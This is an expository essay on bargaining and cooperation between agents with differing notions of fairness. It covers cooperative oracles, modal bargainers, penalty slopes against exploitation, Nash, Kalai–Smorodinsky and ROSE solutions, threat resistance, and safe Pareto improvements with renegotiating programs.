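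Diffractor also splits the original problem into two problems, finding the right oracle and finding the right program for a player to run. The theorems address only the first. For Nash equilibria, the same rule, "choose the action with the highest expected utility", works in every game. Diffractor had no comparable rule for cooperative oracles and designed a separate program for each example.

### Eliminating outcomes without an oracle

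Theorem 1 shows that a good oracle exists, but someone still has to choose it. *Distributed Cooperation* addresses whether players could find a Pareto optimal outcome by themselves, and describes a procedure in which they take turns ruling outcomes out. The idea had circulated at MIRI for games with two players and two moves, and the post extends it to any finite game.

The players first divide the space of outcomes into small cells, and represent each cell by the utilities at its midpoint. Dividing the p-and-q game into four cells gives this table, with player 1's utility first:

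| | q from 1/2 to 1 | q from 0 to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| p from 1/2 to 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | −0.25, 1.25 |
| p from 0 to 1/2 | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A player rules out a cell by adopting a Kakutani map under which it never accepts any point in that cell. Each round of the procedure then works as follows:

1. A random number generator makes one player responsible for each cell that the players have already ruled out.
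2. Each player adopts a new Kakutani map that rules out all the cells it is responsible for.
3. A player may also rule out cells that are still open, but it has to start with the one it likes least and work upwards.
4. If more than one cell is left, the players begin another round with a new random assignment.

At the start, every cell is open. Player 1 likes the top right cell least, because it cooperates there and player 2 mostly doesn't. It can rule this cell out by cooperating less than half the time whenever player 2 does. It can't also rule out the bottom right cell, its next worst, because it would then have no acceptable response to a low q. In the same round, player 2 rules out the bottom left cell.

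This leaves the top left and bottom right cells. Both players prefer the top left, but whether they can reach it depends on who is responsible for the two cells already eliminated. If each player is responsible for the cell it eliminated, neither can do anything more, for the same reason as before. If player 1 is responsible for both, it has no valid strategy, because cells include their boundaries. When q is exactly 1/2, every value of p lies in one of the two cells that player 1 has to avoid. Player 2 has the same problem if it is responsible for both.

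In the remaining case, the players swap responsibilities. Player 1 is now responsible for the bottom left cell, where it exploits player 2. It can rule out both this cell and the bottom right one by always cooperating more than half the time. Player 2 is responsible for the top right cell and rules it out by cooperating more than half the time whenever player 1 does, which leaves only the top left cell.

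So player 1 has given up its own protection against exploitation and relies on player 2 for it. According to the post, taking over another player's eliminations is no real burden, because nobody could have played those cells anyway if the game had ended at that point. This makes sense only if the players can check each other's new strategies, and the procedure assumes that they can do so by simulating those strategies.

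### Why the procedure ends at a good cell

With more players and smaller cells, the procedure can't get permanently stuck while at least two cells are open. Any open cell can serve as a backup. The last player can avoid every cell in which its own strategy differs from the backup's by moving its strategy towards the backup's. Among the remaining cells, the second-to-last player can avoid those in which its own strategy differs, and so on. Every cell except the backup therefore has a player who can rule it out.

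The last player can eliminate its least favourite open cell if its strategy is different in some other open cell, which can then be the backup. If its strategy is the same in all open cells, we move to the player before it. Any two cells differ in at least one player's strategy, so some player can always eliminate a cell. The random generator will eventually produce an assignment that allows this.

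The surviving cell is Pareto optimal among the midpoints. If an eliminated cell were a Pareto improvement on the survivor, every player would rank it above the survivor, so whoever eliminated it would have had to eliminate the survivor first.

This argument only works if players prefer a Pareto improvement even when their own utility stays the same. They therefore order cells by their own utility first and break ties in the other players' favor, which is the opposite of how players break ties in the pirate game. One commenter thought this ordering was unlikely to follow from any general decision theory.

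A fine grid has many Pareto optimal cells, and which one survives the procedure can depend on the random assignments and on how many cells each player eliminates at a time.

### What the midpoints can hide

A commenter found a serious flaw. The surviving cell may be far from Pareto optimal in the real game, even though the utilities anywhere in a cell get closer to those at its midpoint as the cells shrink.

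In the commenter's example, three players end up in a cell with midpoint utilities (2, 2, 3). Another cell has midpoint utilities (100, 100, 2.9999999). Moving there isn't a Pareto improvement, because the third player would lose a ten-millionth. But an outcome very close to that midpoint is worth (100, 100, 3), which would give the other two players 98 more each without making the third worse off. Smaller cells don't fix this, because the third player's utility at the midpoint may still be slightly below 3.

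For the same reason, a weak cooperative oracle may choose (1/2, 1/2) for the two matchers when (1, 1/2) is available. A limit of Pareto optimal outcomes can be far from Pareto optimal, because a gain for one player isn't a Pareto improvement if another player loses even slightly, but it is if the other player loses nothing.

The person who replied in the thread accepted the flaw and suggested requiring only that no other outcome would make every player better off by more than some small number δ. Small errors in the utilities have little effect on this weaker requirement, and it makes the tie-breaking rule unnecessary. The same person proposed to prove that sufficiently small cells always meet it.

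This guarantee still allows (2, 2, 3) in the example, because the third player gains nothing from moving to (100, 100, 3). In many games the difference between this guarantee and Pareto optimality is slight. Suppose the best outcomes in a two-player game form two edges that meet at a corner when we plot the utilities. If the edges are horizontal and vertical, only the corner is Pareto optimal, but every point on the edges meets the weaker guarantee because no other outcome is better for both players. If the edges meet at an obtuse angle, every point on them meets both standards. The p-and-q game is the second kind, so its players lose almost nothing under the weaker guarantee.

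### Agents that look for proofs of agreement

According to a commenter on *Distributed Cooperation*, the procedure was partly meant to bring cooperative oracles closer to the cooperation that programs such as FairBot achieve through Löb's theorem. Researchers have also tried to get bargaining directly from such programs, called modal agents, which choose their actions according to what they can prove about the other players. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to games with any number of actions by giving the agent one logical formula per action, constructed so that exactly one is true.

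A simple modal bargainer has a list of outcomes it would accept. At step i, it looks for a proof that if it plays its part in the i-th outcome, the other agent will play the corresponding part. If it finds one, it plays its part; otherwise, it moves on to the next outcome. If it reaches the end of the list, it plays a default Nash equilibrium.

Each step uses a slightly stronger formal theory than the one before. To reason about step 2, the agent must be able to prove that the search at step 1 failed. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove that its own searches fail, but a stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one.

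Two such agents agree on an outcome for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate, but only if they reach it at the same step. Suppose Alice and Bob, whose fair points are (12, 12) and (11, 13), both accept (10, 11). If it is third on Alice's list and fourth on Bob's, they can fail to agree and get 8 each. They need to agree on an order in advance, but if they would both accept several outcomes, each has a reason to put the ones it prefers first. One proposed remedy gives up everything in the region where their offers overlap. Under this remedy, if two people are dividing a dollar and each offers all of it to the other, both get nothing.

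Another proposal was for each agent to fill a very long list at random, favouring the outcomes it likes. Each position on Alice's list holds a given acceptable outcome with probability proportional to exp(K × Alice's utility), where K controls how strongly she favours her own interests, and Bob does the same. The chance that both lists have the same outcome in the same position is then proportional to

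exp(K × Alice's utility + K × Bob's utility).

Among the outcomes that both accept, (10, 11) is best for both, so it is the most likely match, about 400 times as likely as (9, 10) when K = 3. The drawback is that the lists must be long. Alice includes (12, 12) about 400 times as often as (10, 11), and Bob favours his own fair point to the same degree, so they can expect to need at least 160,000 positions before both lists have (10, 11) at the same position.

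In a third design, each agent names the utility it will take for itself, and both get 0 if the two numbers aren't jointly possible. The agents work down a list of values for the product of their utilities, from the largest to 0, and consider the outcomes with each product in turn. They have to agree beforehand only on the largest value and the number of steps. If both are biased in their own favour, a list with more steps brings them closer to the point where the limits they set for each other meet, which for Alice and Bob is (10, 11).

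Each of these methods relies on the players sharing an oracle, a grid with common random draws, or a list. The safe Pareto improvements of DiGiovanni and colleagues require the players to share less, since the payoff guarantee holds even if they haven't coordinated on particular improvements.

Modal agents also can't randomise, and *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* finds that matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium among them. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* regards the results on modal agents as the strongest so far on cooperation of this kind, but very limited in scope. As a direction for research, it proposes agents that learn while they play a repeated game, using a method designed for uncertainty that a single probability distribution can't express. It claims only that such agents "arguably" reach Pareto optimal outcomes.

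## Which notion of fairness it pays to hold

A cooperative oracle takes the players' programs, including their fair sets, as given. To find which fair set an agent should want, we can treat the choice as another game, in which each player submits a fair set, the bargaining procedure picks an outcome, and the players get their utilities at that outcome. We can use the p-and-q prisoner's dilemma as an example, since we already have its numbers. In that game, a player can get more than 1 only by reducing the other's utility by 2 for every 1 it gains.

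### Against an opponent that won't change

Suppose player 2's fair point is (0.8, 1.1) and its penalty slope is 0.1, whatever player 1 does. It then lets player 1 have at most

0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U2) = 0.69 + 0.1 × U2.

Player 1 also uses a slope of 0.1 and is choosing between three fair points:

| Player 1's fair point | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.8), the mirror image of player 2's | 0.767 | 0.767 |
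| (1, 1), equality | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| (0.8, 1.1), the same as player 2's | 0.800 | 1.100 |

Conceding is best for player 1, and would be at any positive slope, because player 2's limit on player 1 rises with player 2's own utility. Conceding even more wouldn't help player 1. If player 1's fair point were (0.7, 1.15), both players would accept every point on the frontier between the two fair points, and player 1 could end up with anything from 0.7 to 0.8.

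The differences are small for player 1, though, because it loses only a tenth of what it denies player 2. If it claims 1.1, it loses 0.033 and player 2 loses 0.33. When the slope is gentle, a player loses little by keeping a different notion of fairness.

### When opponents adapt

Yudkowsky's reason for holding out is that some opponents adapt. If all opponents were fixed, everyone would do best by giving in to whoever was most stubborn. An adapter is an opponent that reads player 1's fair set and claims the most that the set allows. If player 1 holds (1, 1), an adapter can get at most 1, so it agrees to equality. If player 1 would accept (0.8, 1.1), the adapter claims that instead.

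Holding (1, 1) therefore gives player 1 a utility of 1 against an adapter and 0.788 against the fixed opponent above, while conceding gives it 0.8 against both. Conceding gains 0.012 against the fixed opponent and loses 0.2 against an adapter. Conceding is better on average only if fixed opponents outnumber adapters by more than 16.5 to 1, or equivalently if adapters make up less than about 6% of the two groups.

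By contrast, an agent that refuses everything except (1, 1) gets 0 from a fixed opponent, so refusing beats conceding only if more than 80% of these opponents are adapters. The intermediate bargains lower that threshold to 6%. This seems to me the best argument for Yudkowsky's scheme, because it lets an agent discourage exploitation without being confident that its opponents will adapt.

### When some opponents accept anything

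The opposite temptation is to claim more than others consider fair. Yudkowsky addressed this in the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, arguing that the penalty must be steep enough to protect a population with a few exploitable members.

We can work out how steep. Suppose a share a of the population is pliable. These agents accept anything, so each agent gets exactly what it claims from them. Everyone else holds (1, 1) with penalty slope s. One agent considers raising its claim from 1 to 1 + d, which would mean granting the other side 1 − 2d.

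Against a pliable agent, it gains d. Against an agent that holds (1, 1), both fall short of 1. Let L be the claimant's shortfall and M the other agent's. The two fair sets require

L = sM and M = 2d + s(d + L),

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

L = s(2 + s)d/(1 − s²).

Claiming more pays if a × d is greater than (1 − a) × L, which simplifies to

a > s(2 + s)/(1 + 2s).

| Penalty slope s | Pliable share above which it pays to claim more |
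|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 0.1 | 17.5% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |

Yudkowsky said that without a penalty, a single pliable agent is enough to make everyone skew their claims. This is a stronger reason for a penalty than the pirate example, because it applies even when nobody is spiteful.

The size of the claim, d, cancels out because the gain and the loss are both proportional to it. So if claiming 1.1 is worthwhile, claiming 1.2 is too, at least until the bargains with other agents become worse than the fallback. The loss also doesn't depend on what the other agent claims. At a slope of 0.1, an agent that claims 1.1 instead of 1 loses 0.021 whether the other agent holds (1, 1) or also claims 1.1 (0.788 − 0.767 in the first table).

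So once the pliable share passes the threshold, every other agent gains by claiming more, however many have already done so. Suppose 20% of the population is pliable and the slope is 0.1. While the rest hold (1, 1), each of them averages 1. When they all claim 1.1, they get 1.1 from the pliable agents and 0.767 from each other, for an average of 0.83, which makes this a second prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky noticed that agents with skewed claims lose a great deal when they meet, and the loss grows as the claims rise. At claims of about 1.43, these agents get nothing from one another and average 0.29.

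The population's protection against a skewed claim comes mostly from the slopes other agents use. If the agent making the claim drops its own slope to 0, the threshold falls only from 17.5% to 16.7% when everyone else uses 0.1, and from 62.5% to 50% when they use 0.5. But an agent with a steep slope does worse whenever it meets someone who sincerely disagrees about what is fair, so each agent would prefer that the others use the steep slopes that deter skewed claims.

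All this assumes that an agent makes the same claim to everyone. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an agent could change its idea of fairness only when facing someone it can exploit. No slope deters this, because the agent never makes its skewed claim to anyone who would punish it. All the losses fall on the agents that accept the skewed claim, which gives them a good reason to stop accepting it.

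### Any shared standard is stable

If nobody is pliable, holding (1, 1) is an equilibrium, but unfortunately so is holding almost any other fair point. Suppose both players have the same fair point (x, y), which is on the frontier and above the fallback for both. Player 2 lets player 1 have more than x only if player 2 gets more than y. No outcome gives them both more, since (x, y) is on the frontier. Player 1 therefore can't get more than x by submitting a different fair set, and by the same argument player 2 can't get more than y.

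For example, suppose both players consider (1.4, 0.2) fair and use a slope of 0.1. If player 2 decides that it deserves equality and switches to (1, 1), its payoff drops from 0.2 to 0.15. Player 1 loses far more, dropping from 1.4 to about 0.92, but player 2 still has no selfish reason to switch.

The penalties thus enforce whatever standard the players share, without pushing it towards equality. Yudkowsky hoped that incentives would lead everyone to a "Galactic Schelling Point". Incentives can keep agents at such a point once all of them expect it, but something else has to create that expectation.

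Programs that read each other's code have the same problem, since almost any split that beats the fallback is an equilibrium between some pair of programs. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have large sets of equilibria, and conclude that game theory should recommend one of them as a focal point. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, similarly proves that when agents treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do, any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everyone can be an equilibrium between them. Treutlein's agents live in distant parts of the universe and can't communicate, so they depend even more on a standard that each can work out alone.

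### Enforcing a standard in the ultimatum game

An agent can enforce any point it chooses by accepting unfair offers only sometimes, as Alice could with Bob's demand for (11, 13). Diffractor's 2018 post on cooperative oracles gives a rule of this kind for the ultimatum game. In this game, player A proposes how to divide $100, and if player B rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

Suppose B thinks $50 is fair. Under Diffractor's rule, B always accepts $50 or more, and rejects a lower offer of x dollars with probability

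y(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where y is a number from 1 to 2. If A offers $40 and y is 1, B rejects the offer with probability 10/60, or one in six. On average A gets 60 × 5/6 = $50 and B gets 40 × 5/6 = $33⅓. Flat rejection would have left both with nothing.

In general, A's average payoff from an offer below $50 is

50 − (y − 1)(50 − x).

At y = 1, A gets $50 on average whatever it offers, so it faces no real penalty, and a pirate would exploit this. Any larger y gives A a reason to offer $50. At y = 2, A loses a dollar for every dollar it tries to gain. The $40 offer then fails a third of the time, which leaves A with $40 and B with $26.67 on average.

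The rule works equally well with a number other than 50, and Diffractor admits that it offers no elegant way to choose one. If B demands more, more opponents will make offers B has to reject, and if B demands less, more opponents will exploit B.

Suppose B enforces $70, with y just above 1. Proposers who adapt to B's rule offer $70. Proposers who always offer $50 are rejected 40% of the time, so B gets about $30 from them on average. If B enforced $50, it would get $50 from both kinds. Enforcing $70 is therefore better if more than half of the proposers adapt. This is a problem for anyone who defends fairness on the grounds that opponents adapt, because demanding more becomes more profitable as more opponents adapt.

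Deterrence also depends on B seeing what A has claimed. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict can then happen even though both know each other's preferences, and the risk is greater when observation is noisier. In a repeated game, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees the responder's signal of the claim, but deterrence may be impossible if that signal is private. Agents avoid this difficulty if they can read each other's code, but most bargainers can't.

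### Three candidates for the fair point

If incentives don't determine the fair point, agents might still agree on one by following the same principle. Three candidate principles make different assumptions about threats.

The Nash bargaining solution, from Nash's 1950 paper, maximises the product of the two players' gains over the fallback.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution dates from 1975. It rescales each player's utility so that 0 is the fallback and 1 is the most that player could get without leaving the other below the fallback, then selects the point on the frontier where the rescaled utilities are equal. Nash required that removing unchosen outcomes leave the result unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required, roughly, that a player never lose when its options improve.

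Diffractor proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction") in 2022. When two players divide a sum of money, it gives each player what they would get on average if a coin toss decided who names the division and the loser could still walk away.

The table shows how each solution divides $100 between Alice and Bob in four situations, with Alice's share first. Both value money in proportion to its amount, and neither can pay the other with their own money.

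| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, both get nothing | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Without a deal, Alice gets $40 elsewhere | 70, 30 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| Without a deal, Alice makes Bob lose $40 | 70, 30 | 58.33, 41.67 | 50, 50 |
| Bob can't take more than $50 | 50, 50 | 66.67, 33.33 | 75, 25 |

All three solutions give Alice the same gain for having a real alternative. In the third row she has only a way to hurt Bob. The Nash solution gives her as much for this threat as for the alternative, because it depends only on how far each player is above the fallback. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives her less. Under ROSE she gains nothing, because her threat doesn't change how much either player could ask for before the other would prefer to walk away.

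In the last row, the cap doesn't change the Nash solution because it removes only divisions that the players weren't going to choose. Under the other two solutions, losing those options means losing bargaining power. None of these answers seems unreasonable to me, which is a problem because Bob might follow Nash and Alice might follow ROSE, each in good faith, and they would then be $25 apart. If Alice proposes (75, 25) and Bob applies Diffractor's rule with y = 1, he accepts two times out of three, so Alice gets $50 on average and Bob gets $16.67.

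### When players can choose their threats

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions take the fallback as given. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to players who first choose what they will do if bargaining fails. Others extended different solutions in the same way, including Kalai–Smorodinsky. Kalai and Kalai show that if two players know each other's payoffs and can pay each other, all the main versions give the same answer, which Kalai and Kalai call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

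To calculate the coco value, let A and B be the two players' payoffs in money. The players choose the outcome with the highest total and split that total equally. They then adjust the split by the value of a zero-sum game in which player 1 gets (A − B)/2 and player 2 gets (B − A)/2. In Kalai and Kalai's example, only player 1 has a choice. It can decline, which leaves both players with $0, or give up $1 so that player 2 gets $3. The highest total is $2, or $1 each. Player 1 would decline in the zero-sum game, so that game's value is 0 and the equal split needs no adjustment. Player 1 therefore gives up the $1 and player 2 pays it $2, which leaves each with $1.

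Suppose player 1 also has a button that destroys $10 of player 2's money at no cost to player 1. In the zero-sum game, player 1 declines and presses the button, which is worth $5 to it. The coco value is now $6 for player 1 and −$4 for player 2. Player 2 has to pay $7 for a sacrifice that is worth $3 to it, and would have been better off if player 1 had declined without pressing the button. Treutlein finds the same problem with Nash's own solution, where the bargain can be worse than a Nash equilibrium when players choose their threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* attributes the problem to the underlying contest, in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so harming the other side is as good as helping itself.

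The ROSE value replaces this contest with one in which each player only wants money for itself. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy first. Player 2 would reply selfishly, so player 1 pays it just enough to choose the reply with the highest total instead. Player 1 keeps the rest. Let S1 be the most it can get in this way.
2. Define S2 in the same way for player 2.
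3. Let T be the highest total in the whole game. A coin toss decides who goes first. That player gets its S, and the other gets what remains of T.

On average, player 1 gets half of S1 plus half of T − S2. In the sacrifice game, T is $2 and S1 is $0, because player 2 has no choices that player 1 could pay it to change. S2 is $2, because player 2 can get the sacrifice by paying player 1 the $1 it costs to make. So player 1 gets $0 and player 2 gets $2. The button doesn't change this result, because S1 is the difference between the total and player 2's selfish payoff, and the button lowers both by the same amount.

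The threat no longer works, but resisting it has a drawback. Player 1 now makes the sacrifice and only recovers what it loses, whereas under the coco value it would have gained half the surplus. Many people would consider the coco value's outcome fairer.

The ROSE value's resistance to threats is also incomplete. Suppose Bob can choose a job that pays him $10 and Alice nothing, or one that pays him $2 and her $6. The ROSE value gives him $10 and her nothing. If Alice can spoil only the first job, so that it would pay Bob $2, her ROSE value rises to $3 and his falls to $7. She profits because the threat depends on his choice. A more destructive threat earns her nothing extra, which is an improvement on the coco value. Diffractor leaves open whether some other solution could do better.

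Some games also have more than one ROSE point, so even two agents that follow ROSE may have to bargain over which point to use. Treutlein compares only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in detail and concludes that the Nash solution could be a relevant Schelling point.

### The objection from beliefs about opponents

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni doubts that an agent can solve its bargaining problems by settling on a fair demand. He considers a "Fair Policy" of demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are, and argues that it works only if nearly all serious bargainers adopt it or the other side chooses its policy in response to the agent's.

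He finds neither assumption safe. An agent that follows the Fair Policy refuses to let its demand depend on the other side's, because otherwise the other side could exploit it. The other side can reason the same way and may commit to a large demand without looking at the first agent's, expecting many agents to give in.

The same point follows from the population calculation if we read the pliable share as a belief. At a slope of 0.1, an agent that thinks its opponent has a 20% chance of accepting anything and an 80% chance of holding (1, 1) expects to do better by claiming more than 1. If two such agents meet and both are wrong about each other, they each get less than 1, even though each made the best choice given what it believed.

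One reply is that capable agents will reason alike. If two agents' choices are linked closely enough, neither can skew its claim without the other doing the same, and in a symmetric game both do best with (1, 1). DiGiovanni answers that agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice and how they approximate the ideal. They also won't necessarily converge on the most effective way to bargain, because that depends on whom they expect to meet, and agents with different histories may have learned from different opponents.

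A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested more ordinary reasons for restraint. An agent might see from the other's code that it will refuse a large demand, or might have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni replied that the other agent could equally commit to a large demand and let its opponent read that commitment. He added that if some agents are committed to large demands, insisting on a fair share from everyone is risky too.

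He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He objects only to being certain of this. That seems right to me, and the calculations above support it, since every threshold in them depends on which other agents are in the population.

DiGiovanni's other objection to Yudkowsky's descending list of bargains is that one side may not want to use it. He grants that if both sides do, they avoid conflict and neither gains by claiming more. In his example, an AI system called Friendly shares human values and another called Clippy doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down if the alternative were open conflict. Clippy refuses the procedure because, if it agreed, Friendly would no longer have to fear that conflict and might claim more.

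This effect can be strong in the p-and-q game. Suppose Friendly is deciding whether to claim 1.1 or 1, and Clippy will either accept anything or hold that (1, 1) is fair. If incompatible claims leave both with nothing, claiming 1.1 raises Friendly's expected payoff only if Friendly is more than 91% sure that Clippy will accept anything. With the procedure and a slope of 0.1, the threshold falls to 17.5%. Gentle slopes reduce the loss from a failed attempt to get more, as well as the loss from honest disagreement.

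Friendly could promise to claim no more if Clippy takes part than it would have claimed if Clippy had stayed out. DiGiovanni considers this a possible solution but a hard one to make credible, because Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have claimed otherwise, and it can't do that just by reading Friendly's current demand.

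## What disagreement about fairness costs and whether it can be recovered

When two players have different fair points, they waste part of what they could have shared, even if both are sincere. We can measure the waste in a bargain where one player follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other follows the Nash bargaining solution.

### A bargain between two principles

Two farmers, player 1 and player 2, can pump water from a shared spring, but only if both maintain the pump. Without a deal, both get 0. Only player 1 can use the water that flows at night, which is worth 5 to player 1. Both can use the water that flows by day, and all of it is worth 5 to player 1 or 10 to player 2. They can divide the day water in any proportion and let any of the water, day or night, go to waste. The utilities they can reach fill a region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0), and the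 Pareto frontier is the line from (5, 10) to (10, 0).

Nash's rule selects (5, 10), where player 1 gets the night water and player 2 gets all the day water. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (6.67, 6.67), because each player could get at most 10 and this point gives both the same share of that maximum. It gives player 1 a third of the day water as well. Suppose player 1 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 follows Nash. With a penalty slope of s on both sides, the limits they set for each other are

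U2 ≤ 6.67 − s(6.67 − U1) and U1 ≤ 5 − s(10 − U2).

| Penalty slope s | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 0.1 | 4.65 | 6.46 |
| 0.2 | 4.24 | 6.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 4.44 |

With no penalty, the result is Armstrong's outcome, and the players waste a third of the day water. At a slope of 0.2, they waste 38% of the day water and 15% of the night water. The disagreement itself therefore causes most of the waste of day water, and the penalty causes the rest, along with all the waste of night water. Player 2 can't use the night water, and withholds some of it from player 1 only to discourage the claim to a third of the day water.

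Each player would do better by giving in. Player 1 would get 5 instead of 4.24 by accepting Nash's point, and player 2 would get 6.67 instead of 6.18 by accepting the other point. They hold out because other opponents they might meet would exploit a player that gives in.

### Why the players can't simply fix the waste afterwards

Once the players have settled on (4.24, 6.18), they can both see that water is being wasted, because every point on the frontier between (5, 10) and (6.91, 6.18) is at least as good for both of them. If they have a rule to move to the midpoint of that stretch in this situation, they get (5.95, 8.09) and waste nothing.

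If they know about the rule in advance, however, it changes what they want to claim. The table shows what happens if player 2 holds Nash's point and player 1 chooses among three claims, with a slope of 0.2 throughout:

| Player 1's fair point | Result without the repair | Result with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 10), the same as player 2's | 5, 10 | 5, 10 |
| (6.67, 6.67) | 4.24, 6.18 | 5.95, 8.09 |
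| (8, 4) | 3.63, 3.13 | 6.72, 6.56 |

With the repair, player 1 gets more as its claim becomes more skewed, whereas it would get less without the repair. This is because a worse first result for player 2 leaves more of the frontier that favours player 1 available. Player 2 has the same incentive. If player 1 claims (6.67, 6.67), player 2 gets 8.09 with the repair by insisting on Nash's point and only 6.67 by agreeing.

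A different rule wouldn't solve this. Player 1 wants player 2 to get at most 6.67, because player 2 would gain by disagreeing if it got more. For the same reason, player 2 wants player 1 to get at most 5. Every point on the frontier exceeds at least one of these limits, so any complete repair that both players expect rewards at least one of them for disagreeing. The most they can recover without rewarding disagreement is (5, 6.67), where the penalties have also disappeared.

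A repair that nobody foresees doesn't weaken the deterrent, but players who read each other's code will usually foresee it. To keep the deterrent, they have to make their claims as if the waste would not be repaired.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) shows how players can do this when representatives bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

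In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain. If both send armies, Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoff of −3 represents a war. The countries could instead send only their leaders, without armies. The payoffs would be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1. But a country that brings an army gets 5 against a country that doesn't, which gets −5. Each country therefore does better by bringing an army, whatever the other does.

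Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts, but can't predict what the two representatives will do. The parliaments can still improve the result by telling the representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each instruction takes effect only if the other parliament gives the same one.

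The representatives now face the same table as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, the leaders clash harmlessly and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All other results stay the same. If the representatives play the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. Under the original instructions, this leads to war one time in 16, so the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

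The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities or agree on who deserves the desert. They need to assume only that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scales of the utilities. Finding a safe Pareto improvement from these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new actions and give them any feasible payoffs.

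Later papers vary the setting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that the other side can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone who chooses which game a group will play but cannot predict which equilibrium the group will reach.

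A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement against threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves a market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, but if she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Bob has to convince Alice that his agent cares about the burned money.

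The farmers could also tell their representatives to bargain as if the surplus water would be wasted, and then use it. But they would have to decide who gets it, and they already disagree about that. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the problem of selecting among safe Pareto improvements.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem for players who submit programs that can read each other. Each player chooses the program that is best given its beliefs about the other's program, and these beliefs may be wrong, so the programs' default actions may lead to conflict. A renegotiating program then does the following:

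1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. Each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the default outcome. The set can depend on the other program.
4. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal in the overlap. Otherwise, both programs play their defaults.

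This resembles Garrabrant's bargaining procedure, applied a second time to the gains that the first attempt missed. The players don't have to name the same improvement, as long as their sets overlap. They have to use the same rule in step 4, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule over another, since a player can offset any difference by changing its set.

Each player's minimum is the larger of what it already has and the lowest payoff it gets anywhere on the frontier. In the spring example, the lowest frontier payoffs are 5 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. Player 1 can safely offer every outcome that gives player 2 only its minimum and gives player 1 at least its own minimum. The same rule applies to player 2 with the roles swapped.

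From (4.24, 6.18), player 1 therefore offers the outcomes in which player 2 gets 6.18 and player 1 gets anything from 5 to 6.91. Player 2 offers those in which player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets anything from 6.18 to 10. The only outcome in both sets is (5, 6.18).

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding these offers never makes a player worse off by its own estimate, given two assumptions about its beliefs. First, the player must be certain that any program that doesn't renegotiate will treat the player's new program exactly as it would treat the player's default program. Second, the player must be certain that the other player won't withdraw any of its own offers in response, though the other player may add some of the same outcomes. The second assumption is plausible because the extra offers never give the other player more than it already has or could get by conceding everything.

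The proof compares outcomes with and without the extra offers. If the other program accepts none of them, nothing changes. If it accepts some, the new outcome is at least as good for both players, provided that the rule in step 4 makes no one worse off when the overlap gains outcomes that are better for everyone. So each player is willing to make the offers, and if both do, each gets at least its lowest frontier payoff. The result also assumes that a player makes the offers even if it expects no gain or loss from them.

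In the spring example, the guarantee returns all the night water to player 1, but 38% of the day water is still wasted. Recovering no more than this is sensible in one respect, because player 1 gets exactly 5, the same as if it had accepted Nash's point, and so still gains nothing by disagreeing with this opponent.

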